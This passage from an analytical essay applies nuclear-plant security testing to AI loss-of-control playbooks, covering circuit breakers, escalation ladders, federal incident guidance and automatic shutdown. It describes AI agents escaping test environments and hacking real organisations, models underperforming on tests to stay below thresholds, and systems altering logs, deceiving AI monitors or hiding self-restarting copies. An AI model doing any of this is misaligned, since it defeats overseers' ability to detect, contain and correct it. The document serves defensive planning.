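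In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the larger role for owners and the change to how the agency describes results, according to the commission secretary's memo, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The staff had asked for two NRC-run exercises per inspection, arguing that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners rejected the request and kept one, along with an inspection of an exercise that the owner runs. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise run by the owner.

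The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the wider overhaul on the grounds that it draws on 25 years of experience and keeps the goals of security inspections while using about half the resources. The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly. Lyman calls the plan to observe owners' exercises legally dubious. US law requires the agency to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results, though it lets the commission decide what is necessary. The better results since the 1990s are a fair reason to spend less on testing, but they came from exercises that the NRC ran, and the improvement may not last without NRC-run exercises.

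### What a passed exercise shows

A successful mock attack shows that a weakness exists, unless the attack succeeded because of some artificial feature of the exercise. A failed one shows only that one team, with the time, information and equipment it had, did not succeed by the routes it tried. The Rule of Three doesn't apply to failed attacks, because the team didn't choose its attacks at random and a real attacker won't either.

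Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack a procedure, and a red team tries 100 of them at random. If 30 would succeed, the team has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one would succeed, it has a 10% chance. If the team finds none, that is good evidence that the procedure doesn't have many weaknesses but poor evidence that it has none, and an opponent with more time needs only one. A skilled team does better than these figures because it tries the most promising attacks first, but it may miss the same weaknesses the designers missed.

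A result is therefore useful only with a record of what the team knew, how long it had and what it wasn't allowed to try. If a plant stops attackers who weren't allowed to use narrow openings, its defenses at those openings remain untested.

Owners also need to test again after a change. If engineers replace the alarm's software, the 3,000 successful releases are evidence about the old software, but the engineers can run the same tests on the new version. Repeating an old attack is less useful. If a red team got in through an unlocked side gate and the owner then locked it, sending the team back to the gate would test only the lock. The team should know about the fix and look for a way around it.

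Even without a deliberate change, guards leave, equipment ages and attackers learn. The NRC's background paper reports that, after many rounds of testing, exercises still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in security plans.

Full exercises take a lot of staff time. Under the programme in place before the overhaul, a force-on-force inspection took about 393 hours of inspectors' time, not counting the guards' and attackers' time. The invented plant's engineers could run tests that take much less time. After each change, they could spend an afternoon around a map with someone who plays the former employee and knows the whole procedure, including the new mechanical gauge. Once a year, that person could try to set off the alarm with a can of test gas while an observer on the road records where the staff gather and how long the hall stays empty. Everyone would need to know a code word meaning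 that a real leak has started.

The engineers should also invite the local fire service and lock the main gate, as the plant might during an attack. If the fire engine is still outside when the supervisor finishes counting, the plant has the same problem as Salem and Hope Creek.

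## Applying the checks to emergency playbooks for AI

Researchers and governments have recently begun writing emergency playbooks for AI systems. Most deal with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be very difficult or impossible. Nobody has managed a large incident of this kind, so the writers have borrowed from nuclear power, aviation, finance, disaster response and cybersecurity. Some of those fields plan mostly for accidents and others for opponents, and an AI system that breaks its limits could resemble either.

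### What the playbooks borrow

Even the phrase "loss of control" comes from both fields that design against random failures and fields that design against intelligent adversaries. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote a playbook for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked up how older industries use it. It can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, a runaway chain reaction in nuclear power, or an enemy taking over a weapon in defence.

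Stix and colleagues think two things could set off a loss of control. One is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The other is what they call a pure malfunction, which could happen even if developers solved misalignment completely. Since nobody can yet say much about how likely either is, their playbook concentrates on what people can decide: where they use a system, what it can access and what it may do there.

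The main idea borrowed from computer security is least privilege, a rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. An AI system with no connection to a bank's payment network can't send money, whether it is malfunctioning or working against the bank. In that respect the rule works like the invented plant's relief valve. The weak point is the people who grant access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access.

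*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, follows the stages of emergency planning: detect the problem, escalate it to the right people and contain it. It found gaps at each stage. The most important is that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should start an emergency response, so a playbook would have no trigger. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. It also recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on these.

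Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, start from a disaster-response system that already exists. Chinese law divides emergencies into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness.
2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction.

The authorities have used these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, and in February 2025 a national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. For the early phases, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers regularly test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards whenever a model crosses a preset threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the later phases, they suggest suspending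 access to a dangerous model, asking companies that rent out computing power to cut it off, and investigating without assigning blame.

Somani and colleagues point out that an AI model may behave differently in tests, whereas an earthquake doesn't change in response to the seismometer. A model that could recognise a test and had some reason to do badly might stay below the threshold. Developers can also change their minds about what to do when a model crosses it. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They take this as a reason to put such policies into law.

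### Circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for opponents

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) of Wichita State University bases a playbook on the difference between accidents and intelligent adversaries. He first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. An emergency plan can't help with the impossible cases, so he recommends preventing them. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control kept renewing their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer network.

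He then divides the costly cases by cause. Accidental loss of control results from how AI systems interact or how heavily people depend on them. For example, many agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) might compete for electricity or money faster than people can step in. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These act automatically and reset quickly, and he models them on market halts, emergency reactor shutdowns and the automatic disconnections that protect power grids. He argues that accidental trouble ends once the systems are less tightly linked, so a breaker only has to separate them long enough for an investigation.

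For adversaries, he recommends escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Higher authorities approve each new step, and responders keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. He takes the idea from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who described ladders of escalation in the 1960s. His ladders are mainly meant to match the response to the danger and settle in advance who may order each step, whereas theirs were partly meant to signal resolve to an enemy.

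Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit breakers, for accidents | Escalation, for adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems sent against the rogue one |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, national networks split into parts, emergency control of computing power | Networks split or shut down, computing power denied, a joint international response |
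| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, links across borders cut | Power and production shut down despite catastrophic damage |

After stopping an adversarial system, responders also have to remove the threat before they lift any restrictions, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. He imagines a system that has hidden copies of itself, split into pieces, on many people's devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the system when the authorities seem to be lifting their restrictions. After an accident, responders may only need to switch off whatever let the agents coordinate. In both cases, he suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

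The split captures an important difference. A market can reopen 15 minutes after a halt because panic tends to fade, but an opponent can use those 15 minutes to prepare. Some of the details hold up less well under the checks, though.

Gruetzemacher says that the damage needed to justify a class of response should be about as large as the damage the response would do. If splitting a national network would cost £5 billion, the authorities would do it once an incident had done, or would do, roughly that much harm. This rule is sensible for an accident that grows steadily, but an adversarial system might do very little damage until it was too well established to stop, so the damage so far would be a poor guide to when to act.

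He also requires circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken or compromised breaker disconnects the system instead of letting it run. This protects against an AI system that attacks the breaker to stay connected. But it helps a human attacker who wants to stop the service, because he only has to damage the breaker. The risk grows with the size of the breaker, and Gruetzemacher thinks breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be very harmful. He allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people can no longer respond in any other way.

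A circuit breaker doesn't suit one of his accidental scenarios, "slow capture", in which people hand more and more work to AI systems over many years and lose the skills to do it themselves. Nothing moves fast enough to trip the breaker, and tripping it would cut people off from systems they could no longer do without.

### Telling an accident from an opponent

Somebody has to work out which kind of incident is happening before choosing between the two responses. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and lists this as a limitation, but he also says that the response should still work if they work poorly. That is hard to reconcile with having two responses, since a circuit breaker resets quickly and an escalation step stays in place until somebody has verified that it is safe to end it. The kind of incident can be difficult to identify, as in one of his accidental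 scenarios, where several entrenched AI systems reinforce each other's behaviour in a way that resembles an attack, although none of them has that aim.

RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was responsible.

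Ordinary incidents are hard to diagnose too. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that a problem can come from a mixture of training data, later adjustments, documents the system looked up and what the user typed. Investigators may never isolate a single defect, and standard security monitoring misses some of the evidence they would need.

An opponent makes the diagnosis harder by influencing the evidence. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, 900 are malfunctions and 100 involve an AI system working against its operators. A diagnostic check correctly labels 95% of each kind.

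- It labels 855 of the malfunctions and 5 of the opponents as "malfunction". An incident with that label is really an opponent 5 times in 860, or 0.6%.
- If the opponents can alter the logs, and 80 of the 100 now pass as malfunctions, the label is wrong 80 times in 935, or 8.6%.

A test on past malfunctions would give the same result in both cases, because the malfunctions haven't changed, but the right decision may differ. Suppose restarting an adversarial system costs £50 million on average and a thorough investigation costs £2 million. The expected loss from restarting after a "malfunction" label is then £0.3 million in the first case and £4.3 million in the second, so responders should restart in the first case and investigate in the second.

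They can improve the odds by relying on evidence that the system can't reach, such as electricity use or network traffic recorded on separate equipment. This helps only if somebody is checking those records. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

Responders can also put off deciding whether they face a malfunction or an opponent. Stopping the agent, cutting its network access and saving the logs are useful first steps in either case. The diagnosis matters mostly when they decide whether to restart. A playbook could therefore stop a system automatically but always require a person to approve the restart, based on evidence from outside the system. After an accident, this takes longer than a quick reset, and for a service that many people depend on, the delay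 could do serious harm. Such services need another way to run in the meantime.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. These incidents were much smaller than a loss of control in the sense used here, but they are the closest thing to evidence about how one might begin.

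It is reasonable to see the escapes as malfunctions. Security experts told Johnson that the test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. A developer who asks an agent to break into a practice target, in an environment that happens to connect to the internet, shouldn't be very surprised if it breaks into something real. On this view the agent did roughly what it was built to do, and the developer should repair the environment as the plant's engineers would repair a leaking pipe. Some people who work on AI safety add that until a system has aims opposed to its developers' aims, nobody is working against them, so they need reliability more than security.

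Unlike a leaking pipe, an AI agent trying to finish a task may try other routes when the developer blocks the first. For barrier design, such an agent is an adversary because it responds to the defence, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone or escape control.

This case doesn't fit either of Gruetzemacher's two categories well, because it involves neither a breakdown in how systems interact nor an agent intentionally undermining human control. His framework does include a similar example, which he treats as a Class 0 incident. In it, an agent in a data centre spreads malware, and its developers notice, terminate it, and either stop testing the model or move the tests somewhere more secure. That classification seems right for the summer's escapes, to the extent that anyone detected them.

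Developers therefore have good reason to build test environments as if they had to contain an opponent, even if they think of the escapes as malfunctions. An escape caused by weak controls is little evidence either way about whether an agent would also hide from its operators or resist shutdown. Developers should also be careful about drawing conclusions from the number of past escapes, because it depends on how well the companies were watching and will change as they repair the weaknesses and the models improve.

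### The federal practices of October 2026

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test highly capable agents. They were the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The government now prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, so the document has the title NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It has ten practices, which follow the stages of ordinary cybersecurity incident response:

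- **Prepare:** install technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence, and limit or shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

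Johnson adds that the guidance calls for shutdown policies that specify when to take a model or test offline. It also calls for company executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart. This involves people with authority in the decisions where a wrong diagnosis would do the most harm. Executives also have a commercial interest in restarting, so the guidance's call for independent outside auditors is useful too.

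The practices centre on a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. NSA (2026) gives examples such as moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems. The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, because the agencies count those as instructed. An adversary can direct an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, or by tampering with a model so that it misbehaves when triggered.

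Yet the same document tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Its advice on barriers treats the agent as an adversary, while its definition of an incident leaves out human adversaries. These are consistent, because the advice is about what an agent can do and the definition is about who told it to. The agencies also have separate guidance for ordinary cyberattacks.

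The exclusion is awkward for whoever answers the alarm, though. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent is copying customer records to an unknown server. The agent may have found this shortcut on its own, or it may have read a hidden instruction an hour earlier. Cutting it off is the right first step in both cases, but the next steps differ:

| True cause | What responders believe | Likely result |
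|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | An outsider planted an instruction | They remove a suspicious web page and restart an agent that may do the same thing again |
| An outsider planted an instruction | The agent acted on its own | They restrict the agent, and the outsider tries the next one |

An attacker might even want an attack to look like the agent's own mistake. Companies should therefore give both kinds of incident the same trigger and the same first steps, and distinguish them only when the evidence allows. China's authorities did something similar in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. Zhang and colleagues report that officials warned both that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete important data, and that someone might take it over. An industry alliance told users to shut down abnormal behaviour first, then trace the cause. In the United States,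 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also considered attacks, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions together. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

Several of the practices pass the earlier checks fairly well. Under them, developers would have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, hold drills, and secure the monitors against interference. But the monitors are often AI systems too. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models in test environments because there is too much data for people to read. If the monitor and the agent have similar weaknesses, as layers of AI safeguards may, one trick could get past both. A few checks that don't use AI would help, such as a fixed list of the addresses an agent may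 contact, which the practices recommend where possible.

### Speed and preapproved containment

People also use AI agents to break into other organisations, and in those cases the responders know they face an opponent. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The agency had responded to numerous cases at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It says the software lets attackers work faster and attack more organisations, but doesn't change their methods or the weaknesses they look for.

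CISA advises organisations to write and rehearse playbooks for such intrusions, and to name in advance the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". For example, a night-shift technician could disconnect a server without waking a manager. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents speed as the point of the alert. However, CISA doesn't ask organisations in the alert to automate containment, and there is good reason to hesitate, because automatic responses are the fastest but also the easiest for an attacker to trigger on purpose, as the account lockouts showed.

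The invented plant's office network can illustrate the choice. Intruders take over one computer every two minutes, and each costs £10,000 to clean. Disconnecting the network stops them but costs £50,000 in lost work. The plant has four real intrusions a year, and it can respond in one of three ways:

- Managers meet and decide after an hour, when the intruders have 30 computers. They never fall for a false alarm.
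- A duty technician with advance approval decides after six minutes, when the intruders have three computers. She disconnects the network for one false alarm in ten.
- Software disconnects the network within seconds, when the intruders have one computer. It responds to every alarm, real or false.

The table shows the yearly cost of each with no forged alarms, with an attacker who forges 20 a year, and with the same forged alarms plus intruders who spread ten times faster.

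| Who disconnects the network | No forged alarms | 20 forged alarms | 20 forged alarms, faster intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers after a meeting | £1.4 million | £1.4 million | £12.2 million |
| Technician with advance approval | £0.32 million | £0.42 million | £1.5 million |
| Software | £0.24 million | £1.24 million | £1.24 million |

Software is cheapest if nobody forges alarms, but the technician is much cheaper if somebody does, which supports CISA's advice. If the intruders become fast enough, the technician's six minutes is too long and software is cheapest again, even with forged alarms. The meeting is never the best choice, so the case for giving approval in advance is stronger than the case for any particular degree of automation.

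A plant can use different methods for different actions. Software could disconnect a single computer, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while the technician decides whether to disconnect the whole network. An attacker could still trigger many small disconnections, so the software needs to call her once it reaches a set limit. Gruetzemacher's classes follow the same logic. He is comfortable with automatic breakers within one data centre but wary of them for national infrastructure.

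Advance approval also needs protection against misuse. An intruder who steals the technician's password gains her authority to disconnect the network. The alert recommends phishing-resistant logins, which make such thefts harder. CISA also advises defenders to watch for bursts of intense activity, which is a good way to notice current attackers. Some may learn to work more slowly, but they would then lose part of the advantage the software gave them.

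### Running the automatic shutdown through every check

Automatic shutdown is the step AI playbooks borrow most directly from nuclear reactors. Many reactors shut down automatically when they lose power, but cutting the power to an AI system may be surprisingly difficult.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined what would happen if US officials decided to cut power to an escaped AI system. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. If the company didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the computers running the system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that somebody can identify.

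Backup power is another obstacle. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own supply. Operators install backup power so that random power cuts don't interrupt service to customers, and it worked as intended. During an emergency shutdown, the same equipment would keep the rogue system running.

A company could avoid some of these problems by building a shutdown switch into its own data centre. It knows where its computers are, it needs no court order, and it can make the switch cut the backup supply too. The switch doesn't help if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or the company doesn't want to use it. Colgan and colleagues observe that current policy proposals mostly deal with who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

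The following table applies each check to shutting down an AI system when monitoring detects that it has broken its limits.

| Check | Against a malfunction | Against an AI system or a person who responds to the defence | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Developers can estimate how often shutdowns will be needed from past faults | Past escapes are a poor guide, because some went unnoticed and agents may find new routes | Ask how much harm a capable agent could do before the shutdown takes effect |
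| Redundancy | A second monitor or switch covers for a broken one | One trick may deceive several similar AI monitors, and backup generators keep the system running | Add a check that doesn't use AI and a switch that cuts every power supply |
| Trigger | The monitor sometimes misses a fault or raises a false alarm | The system may stay under the threshold or alter the logs, and an attacker may forge an alarm | Record evidence where the system can't reach it, and limit how much one alarm can shut down |
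| Safe state | A system without power does nothing | Copies may be running elsewhere, and an attacker may want the service to stop | Search for copies, and keep another way to run essential services |
| Predictable steps | Staff who know the steps act quickly | A system that knows them may copy itself first or wait for the restart | Choose steps that work even if the opponent knows them, and let a person approve the restart |
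| Testing | Repeated trials give an upper limit on the failure rate | A failed attack rules out only the routes that the testers tried | Have people and AI systems who know the procedure attack it, and repeat this after every change |
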